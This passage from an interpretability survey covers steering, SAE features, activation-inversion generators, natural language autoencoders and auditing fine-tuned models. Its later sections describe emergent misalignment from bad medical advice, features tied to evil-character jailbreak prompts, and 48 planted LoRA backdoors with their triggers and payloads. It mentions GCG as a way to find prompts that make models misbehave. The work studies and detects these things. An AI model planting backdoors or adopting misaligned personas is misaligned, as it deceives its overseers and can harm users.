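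These results show that a label drawn from top texts can fail to predict what steering will do. They are weaker evidence that the top texts themselves are misleading. The label came from a small pool of the model's own answers, and a search of a large corpus might also have found contemplative writing. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also gave the feature's four top answers to two fresh copies of Claude Opus 4.7 without saying where they came from. Both copies described them as introspective reflection on personal thoughts, and neither mentioned disclaimers, although two of the four answers opened with one. That description fits the voice at +500 fairly well, so some of the mismatch came from the original label.

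Two copies saw steered answers instead, and both wrote "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". The top answers couldn't have shown that the framing applies to any topic, because they were all replies to introspective questions. Half of the steered answers were about soup, car engines and flat tyres. Steering can show what a direction does in contexts where it is normally inactive.

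It isn't known how often labels fail in this way. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested 50 Qwen features with a rule they had fixed in advance. The rule flagged one feature, and its steered text was broken. But the rule failed to flag the disclaimer feature, and Qwen's text was already repetitive at the strengths that changed its style, so the test is weak evidence of how common such features are.

### Removing several features at once

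The effect of one feature can also depend on which others a researcher changes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen pushed Qwen away from three features together: the disclaimer feature and two labelled "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos". At −500, pushing along a single feature left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact, but pushing along all three produced recipes that kept the usual layout and replaced the content with invented words and codes, such as "Vc. 100+".

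The combined push was 1.91 times as large, and its size alone might have explained the result. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore pushed the activations by a similar amount along 50 random directions. Invented codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers for the three features and in 6 of 2,400 for the random directions. Five other sets of three features, matched for size, damaged the text in other ways but produced no such codes in 360 answers. The kind of damage therefore depends on the direction of the push as well as its size. The random pushes also reduced word variety by about a third, so they are better as a comparison than as a stand-in for no change.

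It is less clear that the combination matters. A push of similar size along the philosophy-of-mind feature alone produced codes in 1 of 90 answers, compared with 7 of 72 for the combination, but these counts are too small to firmly establish a difference. In Llama, a negative push along one feature damaged 12.5% of unrelated answers, and a push of similar size along three features damaged 20.8%, but each group had only 24 answers.

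### One vector with four effects

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, one of which is writing with negative sentiment. Which task the model performs depends only on the steering strength. Hewitt also trained two vectors that steer towards different tasks, but whose sum steers towards a third, unrelated task. These results contradict the two parts of the linear representation hypothesis that Olah had emphasised, which are that scaling a vector strengthens its feature and that adding vectors combines their features.

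Thresholds in later layers are enough to produce such effects. Suppose one neuron activates when the push exceeds 2, and a second activates when the push exceeds 5 and switches the first off. Then only the first neuron is active at a push of 3, and only the second at a push of 6. If two vectors each contribute 3 to a neuron with a threshold of 5, neither activates it alone, but their sum does.

One objection is that gradient descent will find strange vectors if a researcher optimizes for them, and that these tell us little about directions built from averages or SAEs. Hewitt replies that trained vectors steer better, with less damage to quality, and that an average of high-dimensional activations is not obviously more natural. Hewitt also challenges anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define "natural" and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. The challenge is fair,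 but the experiments show only that such vectors exist and don't establish that they are common. Hewitt accepts that models may use some directions linearly.

Hewitt's results count more against predicting the effects of steering from the highest- and lowest-scoring texts than against using those texts to interpret a direction. A ranking measures where existing activations lie along a vector, and it can be accurate regardless of what adding the vector does. But no single description of the high-scoring texts could predict four unrelated effects, so a description isn't enough to predict the effect of steering at an arbitrary strength. The prediction does work for some directions. Sofroniew and colleagues found that an emotion vector's scores predicted how adding it would change the model's preferences, though they tested this at only one strength.

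The results weaken one reason for reading the extremes, the assumption that texts with the most extreme scores show the same property as the others, only more plainly. If steering strength can change the kind of effect, texts with moderate scores might differ in kind from those at the top. That depends on whether ordinary texts ever score as high as the strengths used for steering, which researchers could check by comparing the two. Reading texts from the whole range of scores would reveal any change in meaning.

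### How sensitive later layers are to a direction

Researchers can also measure a direction's influence without interpreting it. They rotate an activation slightly towards the direction at an early layer, keeping the activation's length the same, and measure how much the activations near the end of the model change. Small rotations usually change them very little, possibly because models suppress minor interference between features.

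In Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, difference-of-means directions for English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell, and male to female changed the later activations at much smaller angles than random directions did. Each direction was built from thirty matched prompts per side. SAE features mostly behaved like random directions. These results are preliminary and cover only three contrasts, but they suggest that the models are more sensitive to at least some directions built from labelled texts than to random ones. SAE features may still have distinctive effects, since large changes along Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's features caused different damage from large changes along random directions.

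In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla split steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT into SAE features and checked whether the feature for the same concept was among the top 20. Across four steering methods and five layers, it was there at most 0.4% of the time. A steering vector and an SAE feature with the same label are therefore not always interchangeable, and the top texts for one are a poor guide to the effects of the other.

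### Effects the model does not normally use

Even a successful intervention can be misleading. In Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network, h₁ tracks the input but has no effect on the output, while h₂ would affect the output but is zero for every input. The direction v̂ = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines them. For the input 1, h = (1, 0, 1). Replacing its score along v̂ with the score for the input 5 adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

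The network normally uses h₃, which the swap didn't touch, even though the result is what we would expect if v̂ carried the input to the output. The difference in score came from h₁, and the swap's effect came from h₂. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the intervention activates a pathway that is normally dormant.

The researchers looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using unfinished sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just as John is giving something to someone. The model completes them with the name that has appeared only once, here "Mary". It chooses the name using the order in which the two names first appeared. The researchers found directions for this order with DAS, the method from the sentiment study that trains a direction for its effect on the answer. They then swapped the scores along these directions between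 sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. A result above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of one MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
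| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping all of the MLP's activations slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, but swapping them along just one direction removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when the part of the direction that can't influence the output was removed. As in the small network, that part seems to have produced the difference in score, while another part of the direction changed the output.

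Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see such cases as facts about the geometry of activations, and argue that a good direction may include a part that has no effect. To show this, they applied the test to h₃, which the small network does use. Removing the ineffective part of h₃ changes the result of the swap above from 5 to 1.8, so h₃ would fail the test too.

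That result depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction shorter than length 1. If that part is rescaled to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' definition of a swap, the output is 5 again. The same is true for the supposedly illusory direction, so the test can't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial there because rotating the coordinates exchanges the directions' roles, so the evidence from GPT-2 matters more.

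Wu and colleagues doubt that evidence too. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that the preference measure can reach about 50% when the probability of the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to this preference, so removing half of it is a large effect for one component. Still, when Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they too found a strong direction in the residual stream and almost nothing in the MLP.

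Sensible top texts and a successful intervention don't necessarily confirm each other, because the scores and the effect can come from different parts of the direction. In an MLP, a researcher can remove the part that has no effect, then repeat the ranking and the intervention. Makelov and colleagues consider residual-stream directions less prone to this problem.

### Regions instead of single directions

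Some of these difficulties may arise because one direction has to keep the same meaning everywhere in activation space. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divides the space into thousands of regions, each with a centre and ten local directions along which its activations vary. One region in Llama-3.1-8B is for the word "National", and its local directions separate historic registers, sports leagues and political committees. The team labelled each end of a local direction separately, using the 12 highest or 12 lowest texts within the region. They found both ends interpretable, and their annotators rarely chose "no pattern", but people in the BERT study also saw patterns in most of the lists from random directions. Steering gives firmer evidence. Instead of adding a vector, Shafran and colleagues moved activations part of the way towards a region's centre. On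 a combined score for concept and fluency, this method's median was about twice that of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and about a third higher in Llama, except at one Llama layer. The centres also beat difference-of-means directions in most settings, but prompting the model worked better than any of these methods.

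## Generating texts that score high instead of searching for them

A corpus search can only return texts already in the corpus. Even the top-scoring text may align only weakly with the direction, or score high for an incidental reason. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, searched 10 million tokens of web text along a direction for wanting to remove safety precautions, and the top passage was a rabbinic saying about repentance. In another of their tests, each doubling of the corpus raised the average cosine similarity of the best match by only 0.025. The alternative is to generate a new text that scores high on the direction.

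### Changing a text token by token

Researchers have long studied image models with activation maximisation, which adjusts an image's pixels little by little until a chosen neuron is as active as possible. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) applied the idea to BERT. Text is harder to optimise than an image because a word can't be changed slightly.

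Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method for finding prompts that make a model misbehave, gets around this by swapping whole tokens. It uses gradients to list promising replacements at each position, tries some of them, keeps the best text and repeats. The results are usually gibberish. *ContextBench* (2025) notes that GCG does nothing to keep the text fluent.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, added a penalty for unnatural text. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), looks for the text t that maximises

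f(t) − λ × (average surprise per token)

Here f(t) is the neuron's activation or the score on a direction, and surprise is a language model's loss on the text. A larger λ gives more natural text but weaker activation. EPO runs several values of λ at once so the researcher can choose among the results.

For a neuron in Pythia-12B that responds to "for example" and "i.e.", EPO found the misspelling "exmaple" and odd combinations such as "ie for example". A corpus search would probably miss these texts, which suggest that the neuron responds to several phrases whose effects add up. But optimisation often gets stuck at a local optimum. Across 60 runs from different random starting texts, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run could have missed the neuron's main role. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) reduced this problem by using better starting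 texts and choosing replacements more adaptively, and it consistently beat earlier methods on SAE features in Gemma 2 2B.

Activation inverters are language models trained to reconstruct a text from its activation, which avoids a separate optimisation for each direction. Training rewards them for reproducing the original text, although many other texts may produce a similar activation. They are also trained only on activations from real texts, and a difference-of-means direction or an SAE feature is usually not such an activation.

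### Training a model to write the texts

De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a generator that accepts any direction in the residual stream. It is a copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B. To give it a direction v, they add v to the copy's residual stream at a placeholder token, after the second layer. They first rescale v to the length of the vector r that is already there:

r′ = r + ‖r‖ · v/‖v‖

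The generator then writes a text x. The original model, whose weights stay frozen, reads x without any added vector, and the score is the highest cosine similarity at any token t:

s(v, x) = max over t of cos(v, h_t(x))

where h_t(x) is the original model's activation at layer 42.

The researchers trained the generator in two stages. The first was supervised learning on 8 million pairs of a direction and a text. In half of the pairs, the direction was an activation and the text was the passage that had produced it. In the other half, the direction was the encoder or decoder vector of an SAE feature, and the text was a passage on which that feature was highly active. The second stage was reinforcement learning. The generator wrote eight texts for each direction, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward counted only the last 16 tokens and included a small penalty for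 length. Neither stage needed labels for what the directions mean, so the researchers could train on as many directions as they could compute.

They tested the generator on 486 activations from web pages it had not seen in training, and subtracted the mean activation before computing each cosine.

| Source of the text | Average cosine with the target |
|---|---|
| Generator, one text | 0.76 |
| Generator, best of 8 | 0.82 |
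| Generator, best of 64 | 0.85 |
| Corpus search, 10 million tokens | 0.57 |
| EPO (64 of the activations) | 0.40 |
| GCG (64 of the activations) | 0.39 |
| Untrained copy with v added, best of 8 | 0.19 |

If the corpus search kept gaining 0.025 each time the corpus doubled, it would need about 10 billion tokens to match the best of eight generated texts. De Schamphelaere and colleagues don't make this extrapolation. Other researchers have searched collections of that size. The comparison with GCG and EPO is rougher, because those methods optimised the cosine without subtracting the mean. Generating 64 texts took 3.35 seconds of GPU time per activation, while GCG took 82 times as long and EPO 280 times as long.

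A text can have a high cosine and still be wrong in some details. One activation came from a news report about how milk differs from mother to mother. The best corpus passage scored 0.47 and the four best generated passages scored 0.87 or 0.88, but all four were about gut bacteria.

The generator was trained only on English web text and features from an English SAE. Across 21 collections covering other languages, programming languages and mathematics, the best of eight generated texts beat the search result from the same collection in 12, lost in 7 and was too close to call in 2. The losses included Hindi, Thai and two languages for computer-checked proofs. Some generated texts were also in the wrong language, such as Polish for a Czech activation.

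Unlike GCG, the generator produces fluent text. Its texts were slightly more predictable per token to another model, Gemma-4-31B, than the passages behind the activations. A judge model rated the generated text at least as coherent as the original passage in 67% of pairs, but about half of all pairs were ties, and it rated the original higher about twice as often as the generated text. The judge also rated the generated texts higher than the untrained model's continuations of the same passages.

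### Recognising a concept from eight texts

Texts that match a direction closely are useful only if they help a reader work out what the direction means. To test this, the team built two kinds of direction for known concepts and asked a judge model to identify each concept from eight texts, choosing among ten descriptions.

For each of 334 concepts in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, a difference-of-means direction was computed from 48 texts that had the concept and 48 that did not. The wrong answers were other concepts of the same genre. Another 119 directions were trained steering vectors for behaviours such as narcissism or resisting shutdown, and their answer choices included the opposite of the right behaviour. The generator had not been trained on either kind of direction.

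| Source of the eight texts | Difference of means (334) | Trained vectors (119) |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Corpus search, 10 million tokens | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Model steered with the vector | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| Labelled texts with the concept | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Untrained copy | 19.5% | 13.2% |

With a single text instead of eight, the generator still reached 93.7% on the difference-of-means directions, while corpus search fell to 42.8%. Corpus search may do badly partly because these directions are similar. Concepts of the same genre shared one set of contrasting texts, and their directions had a median cosine similarity of 0.73. A passage that matches what the directions share will score fairly high on all of them, and a small corpus may contain nothing that matches what distinguishes each one.

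The 95.8% covers only concepts found in ordinary text. The benchmark also has 166 concepts from code and mathematics. With those included, the generator identified 85.0% of the concepts and corpus search identified 48.8%. The generator identified only 42.1% of the mathematics concepts, but the judge identified only 50.0% of them even with labelled texts, so the concepts themselves were hard to tell apart.

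The generator's own tendencies can also mislead a reader. For the concept "structured lists", all 64 of its texts were lists, but the items were political and the judge relied on the content.

### Features it misses and descriptions that are too narrow

The team next gave the generator the encoder vectors of 512 features from an SAE it had not trained on. For 89% of the features, the best of eight texts activated the feature, and for 31% it did so more strongly than anything in 10 million tokens of web text. For 6.5% of the features, none of 64 texts activated it.

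Most failures were among rare features. In the rarest quarter, the best of eight texts activated the feature 62% of the time, compared with at least 97% in each of the other quarters. Failure rates also varied by the kind of feature. In a larger sample of about 2,000 features, the generator failed on 1.6% of topic features and 4.5% of word features, but on 25% of features for lists and tables and 38% of features for templates.

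The features that the generator missed do occur in ordinary text. In a scan of 60.8 million tokens, they were active a median of 2,760 times. A language model that read 16 corpus passages for each feature, without seeing the direction, wrote texts that activated 95% of features, compared with 89% for the generator on the same set. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that the direction alone doesn't specify the context in which such a feature is active. If so, any method that starts from a single direction could have the same difficulty. Further training on the missed features did not help. After one attempt, the generator could activate 26 features it had missed but could no longer activate 304 others.

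Generated texts also led to worse descriptions than corpus passages did. An explainer model described each feature from either 16 generated texts or the 16 top corpus passages, and the team tested the descriptions by detection on held-out text.

| Description written from | Active passages accepted | Inactive passages rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Generated texts | 38% | 99% |
| Corpus passages | 71% | 91% |

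Paulo and colleagues had found that descriptions written from top passages alone were narrow, and those written from generated texts were narrower still. For example, one feature responds to reports of scientific findings. Its best generated text activated it more strongly than any corpus passage did, but the top four generated texts were variations on one sentence about an analysis that identified known compounds, so the explainer described that sentence pattern. The corpus passages mentioned epilepsy genes, a cancer drug and new genetic variants. From these, the explainer described scientific discovery in general, and that description predicted the feature much better.

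The generated texts were less varied than corpus passages. On a measure of variety, eight generated texts for a feature were equivalent to 2.2 distinct ones, compared with 2.9 for eight corpus passages. This is probably because the reward depends on how well each text matches the direction and not on variety. Choosing the most varied 16 of 64 generated texts barely improved the descriptions.

The test probably exaggerates the gap. All the held-out passages came from a corpus, which favours descriptions written from corpus text, and the explainer received nearly twice as much text when it used corpus passages. Even so, the generated texts seem more useful for suggesting what a direction is about than for establishing how broad its meaning is.

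### Describing an activation in words

Another approach is to train a model to describe an activation instead of writing an example. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. A verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z. A reconstructor sees only z and has to recover h. Training minimises the squared error

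‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true, so the team first fine-tuned both copies on summaries in which Claude described what a model might be attending to in a passage. After the main training, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) description can mention things that the text has not yet reached. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the NLA's description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, which the model then used as its rhyme. The researchers replaced "rabbit" and related words in the description with "mouse" and its equivalents, and steered the model with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. This changed the rhyme as intended about half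 the time.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared their generator with an NLA for the same Qwen model. On the concept tests, the NLA identified 92.8% of the difference-of-means directions and 85.7% of the trained vectors, neither clearly different from the generator's results. The NLA did better than the generator on 102 short passages that suggest a concept without naming it. For example, one passage suggests war by mentioning a telegram, a ration book and a man's photograph. At least one of eight outputs named the concept for 48.0% of passages with the NLA, 28.4% with the generator and 8.8% with corpus search. The NLA's outputs were about four times as long as the generator's, but its result was still 45.1% when the researchers cut them to a similar length.

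However, many of the claims in these descriptions are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the theme of a text were more often right than claims about names or details, and that claims that recurred at several tokens were also more reliable. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use the reconstructor to check whether any one claim was true.

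The post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this check more severely on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. One NLA was initially fine-tuned on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. It later explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normally trained NLA. A judge found only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible, and only 7.6% of the normal NLA's, down from 21% before reinforcement learning. The first NLA may have reconstructed activations well partly because the false descriptions still quoted the last token of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which covers the last token, explained 67% of the variance. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the rest of a description is true. Larger models may do better, since the same post reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were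 plausible, though only 24% of its claims about details were.

Newer work tries to reduce the false claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) also found that training makes descriptions more useful for predicting what a model will do but adds unsupported details. Chen's alternative rewards a description for narrowing down the range of activations that fit it, not for matching a single one, which kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) extended NLAs to make fewer false claims and to use activations from several layers and tokens, but found that long training can harm performance on some auditing tasks.

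### What running the model can verify

An example text is easier to check than a description, because anyone with access to the original model can run it on the text and measure the cosine with the direction. Assessing a description requires a person, a judge model or a reconstructor. The cosine shows whether the text as a whole activates the direction, but not which part of its content is responsible.

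In one of De Schamphelaere and colleagues' tests, the activation came from the end of a question about the capital of the largest island nation. Seven of eight generated texts correctly named Indonesia, while the NLA's descriptions suggested Australia or New Zealand. The cosines didn't separate the right answer from the wrong one. In the generated texts, they peaked at the final "at" of phrases such as "capital is located at" and were near zero on "Indonesia". The NLA's descriptions reached similar cosines at similar words. Measuring the cosine at each token shows where a text matches the direction, and rewriting the text one part at a time would show which parts the match depends on.

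The generator produces texts only for the high end, because its reward is the highest cosine with v. To get texts for the low end, a researcher has to give it −v. Reversing the direction makes sense for a difference-of-means direction, but the reverse of an SAE vector may not represent anything. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried both signs only for directions from backdoors they planted by fine-tuning, so it is unclear how well the generator works on reversed directions in general.

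The generator writes a text even for a meaningless direction, and a reader could easily find a theme in it. Its texts for random directions had an average cosine of only 0.05, which gives a baseline for judging the texts it writes for −v. A score near that baseline is a reason for doubt, but the text can still be informative. Some texts in the backdoor tests mentioned the planted content even though their cosines were barely above the baseline.

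## Experiments with fine-tuning whose content is known

A planted fine-tune is a model that researchers have trained on content they chose. Because they know the content, they can check whether a method finds it. Experiments with these models are the natural first test of whether the highest- and lowest-scoring texts can show what training did to a model. But the methods in these experiments don't all measure the same kind of change, and some don't use such texts.

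### What can change between two models

Suppose that a direction v tracks some property in the original model. Let h be the activation of a token in that model, and h′ the activation of the same token in the fine-tuned version. Comparing the two models can reveal four kinds of change:

- **A new direction.** The fine-tuned model represents a property that the original model did not.
- **A changed direction.** Both models represent the property, but along different vectors.
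- **Changed scores.** The direction still means the same thing, but texts lie at different points along it.
- **Changed use.** Texts have the same scores as before, but later layers respond to those scores differently.

It is hard to establish that a direction is new. Some researchers have used crosscoders, relatives of SAEs that learn a single dictionary for two models at once. Some dictionary entries seemed to have no direction in the base model, so researchers took them for concepts that fine-tuning had introduced. Later work showed that the crosscoder's training loss can produce this result even for concepts that both models represent.

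To study how fine-tuning changes directions, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic took an SAE for the original model, continued training it on either the fine-tuning data or the fine-tuned model, and tracked how each feature changed. Old directions fit some fine-tuned models better than others. An SAE for the base version of Mistral-7B still worked reasonably well on a version fine-tuned for mathematics, but one for Gemma-2b did much worse on a version fine-tuned for coding. When the fit is poor, as with Gemma, ranking texts along the old directions may not be a good guide to the new model.

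Ranking texts by score doesn't show whether fine-tuning changed how the model uses a direction. Suppose a later neuron computes w × s, where s is a text's score, and fine-tuning raises w from 0 to 2. Every text keeps its score, so the extreme texts stay the same, but the property now affects the output. To find this change, a researcher would have to steer the original and fine-tuned models along the direction and compare the results, or look at later layers.

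The highest- and lowest-scoring texts seem best suited to finding changes in scores, but a researcher who compares two models' lists of these texts can miss even these changes. In an invented example, v is a direction for financial risk.

| Text | Original score | After a uniform change | After an uneven change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock tip | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Casino advert | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
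| Weather report | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Pension question | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Savings guide | −2.0 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| Safety manual | −3.0 | −2.5 | −3.0 |

The top two texts and the bottom two are the same in every column. The uniform change adds 0.5 to every score, which can't alter the order. The uneven change affects only two texts in the middle, where someone reading the extremes wouldn't look.

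Ranking the texts by their change in score, v·h′ − v·h, reveals the uneven change, with the pension question first at +1.0 and the weather report last at −1.0. The average change does not reveal it, because +1.0 and −1.0 cancel out. After the uniform change, all six texts tie in the ranking, but the average change is 0.5. The ranking and the average are therefore both worth computing. The researcher also has to subtract the same mean activation from both models' activations, because subtracting each model's own mean would remove a uniform change.

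The average change can be computed without choosing v in advance. Since

mean(v·h′ − v·h) = v·δ, where δ = mean(h′ − h),

the vector δ gives the average change along every direction at once. Among all directions of length 1, the average score rises most along δ itself, so researchers can treat δ as a direction and try to interpret it. Subtracting one model's activations from another's makes sense here because fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights and usually leaves most of the structure in place. The coordinates of two separately trained models would have no such correspondence.

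### Traces in unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, computed δ for 33 planted fine-tunes of seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example about baking cakes. Six learned from harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and six learned a guessing game in which the model hides a word. The last learned to prefer cats after training only on sequences of numbers.

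The team ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 passages of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations separately for each of the first five tokens. They interpreted these averages with vocabulary projection, steering, and Patchscope, a tool that inserts a vector into a prompt that repeats each of several words, and records which word the model predicts next.

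For a model that had learned risky financial advice, the top Patchscope tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". For the model trained on numbers, they included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When this model was steered with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it mentioned "a cozy cat coffee". A grader model judged 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens relevant to the training content, depending on the model and the type of fine-tune. These figures are for the best token position in each case, so a researcher who didn't know the training content would probably have seen somewhat weaker results.

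The experiment shows that the direction δ contains information about the training content. It uses the web passages only to obtain activations and doesn't rank them, so it doesn't show whether the texts that score highest on δ would also reveal that content.

To measure how useful the traces are, the team gave them to an auditing agent based on GPT-5. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models before describing what the fine-tuning was for. A grader model, given the correct answer, scored the description from 1 to 5.

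| What the agent had | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Prompting only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Even without sending any prompts, the agent with activation differences did much better than one that could send fifty. But a grade of 2 did not require much detail. For the false facts, the agent only had to identify the general topic, such as cake baking, while higher grades required specific claims, such as a particular oven temperature. The traces therefore revealed the subject of the training much better than its details. Prompting worked well for the guessing game because those models described the game when asked.

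Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by making cake-related words more likely everywhere. To test this, the team ran both models on the same text and gave the fine-tuned model's activations the original model's score along δ:

h″ = h′ + ((h − h′)·u)u, where u = δ/‖δ‖

This increased the fine-tuned model's loss on the fine-tuning documents, so the shift had been improving predictions there. On ordinary web text, it lowered the loss for the Qwen and Llama models, so the shift had been making predictions worse. For a small Gemma model, the loss on web text rose slightly, but by about as much as in the control, where the team replaced scores along differences between randomly chosen pairs of activations. Purely random vectors would have been too easy a comparison because a model may hardly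 respond to them.

If overfitting explains the traces, they should fade when the training data has no constant theme. To test this, the team mixed ordinary web text into the training data of three small models, while keeping the number of false-fact documents at 40,000. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of the two kinds of text, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition reduced the traces to the baseline, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The Qwen and Gemma models had much less of this problem. A model can therefore learn much of the planted content without leaving a trace strong enough for these tools to detect.

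### Features that bad advice strengthened

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad advice can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI attributed this effect in GPT-4o to a small number of SAE features, which they named "misaligned persona" features. In a smaller experiment the same year, researchers looked for similar features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and relied on the texts that scored highest and lowest on them to interpret them.

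The researchers fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice. They then ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the medical questions from the training set and recorded the activation at the last token before the assistant's answer. δ is the fine-tuned version's average activation minus the original's. They computed the cosine similarity between δ and the decoder vector of each of 131,072 SAE features, and kept the 200 features with the highest values. If a decoder vector has length 1, the average change in score along it is ‖δ‖ times this cosine, so these were the features along which the average score rose most.

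To find out what the features meant, the researchers ran the original model on 500,000 chatbot conversations and 500,000 samples from the Pile. For each feature, they read the 20 texts from each collection on which it was most active. Claude labeled each feature based on the top eight texts from each collection and rated how relevant the feature was to misalignment. The researchers also steered the model with each feature on 32 multiple-choice questions, each with one acceptable and one misaligned answer. Using all this evidence, they picked ten features in each model by hand.

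One of the Llama features was most active on jailbreak prompts that ask the assistant to play an evil character with no restrictions. Steering with this feature made the model describe plans for mass destruction when a user offered it a wish. Another was active on "AntiGPT" prompts, which ask for the opposite of the assistant's normal answer, but also on other text about opposites and antonyms. Someone who saw only the AntiGPT prompts might have labelled it a jailbreak feature. The ten Qwen features included ones for cruelty, sarcasm and fictional villains such as Sauron.

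Steering with the features and removing them both supported these interpretations. Removing the ten features at a single layer significantly reduced the rate of misaligned answers in each model, and the answers stayed coherent. Some misaligned answers remained, so the features don't account for all of the misalignment.

In this experiment, the average difference identified which features to read, and the extreme texts suggested what those features meant. Comparing each feature's top texts before and after fine-tuning might have shown no change, since a feature can become more active on medical questions while the same jailbreak prompts stay at the top. Because the top texts came from the original model, the method assumes that the features kept their meaning after fine-tuning. Removing the features from the fine-tuned models reduced misbehaviour, which supports this assumption.

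Fine-tuning the models on good medical advice also strengthened many of the same features, though by less than bad advice did. One tentative explanation is that the original training had suppressed these features and that any further fine-tuning partly undoes that suppression. Without the good-advice control, the researchers could have attributed the whole rise to the bad content. A preliminary repeat with three random seeds gave fairly stable sets of features, so the shifts don't seem to be accidents of one training run.

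The result also depended on where the researchers measured activations. One Llama feature, which is active just before discriminatory quotations and often on the opening quotation mark, may have made the list because they measured just before the assistant's answer. SAEs trained only on general text also revealed far fewer features relevant to misalignment than SAEs also trained on chats. More importantly, Claude's ratings and the multiple-choice questions were both designed to find misalignment. The experiment is therefore better evidence that extreme texts can help explain a change researchers already suspect than that they can reveal an unexpected one.

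### Triggers and payloads of planted backdoors

A backdoor makes a model produce a particular output, the payload, when a particular trigger appears in its input. De Schamphelaere and colleagues planted 48 backdoors to see whether their text generator could find both the trigger and the payload. They had not trained the generator on any directions from backdoors.

They planted the backdoors with a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains a small addition to it. In the smallest version, the addition is the product of two vectors, a and b, so for an input z the layer computes

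Wz + (a·z)b

The vector a determines which inputs the adapter responds to, and b determines what it adds, so the researchers have two directions to interpret. The read direction, a, should correspond to the trigger. The write direction, which is b mapped into the residual stream by the MLP's output matrix, should correspond to the payload.

Thirty-two of the triggers were thematic words, such as "Norway", "violin" or "dog", and 16 were three-digit codes, such as 864. Each payload was a short list of related words, such as "rage, hate, destroy". Backdoors with numeric triggers responded to 95.3% of new prompts that contained the right code and to only 0.1% of prompts with other codes. The rate was 4.5% for codes that closely resembled the trigger.

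The team generated 16 texts for each direction and counted how many named the trigger or contained a word from the payload. For comparison, they searched up to 10 million passages of 32 tokens each, or about 320 million tokens.

| What the texts should name | Source of the texts | Thematic triggers | Numeric triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Generator | 69% | 0% |
| Trigger | Corpus search | 49% | 5% |
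| Payload | Generator | 85% | 21% |

The comparison for thematic triggers is rough because the corpus search covered only 16 of the 32 backdoors. The generator did far better than corpus search on the payloads. At most 2% of texts matched the payload of a different backdoor, so chance matches on common words don't explain the generator's success.

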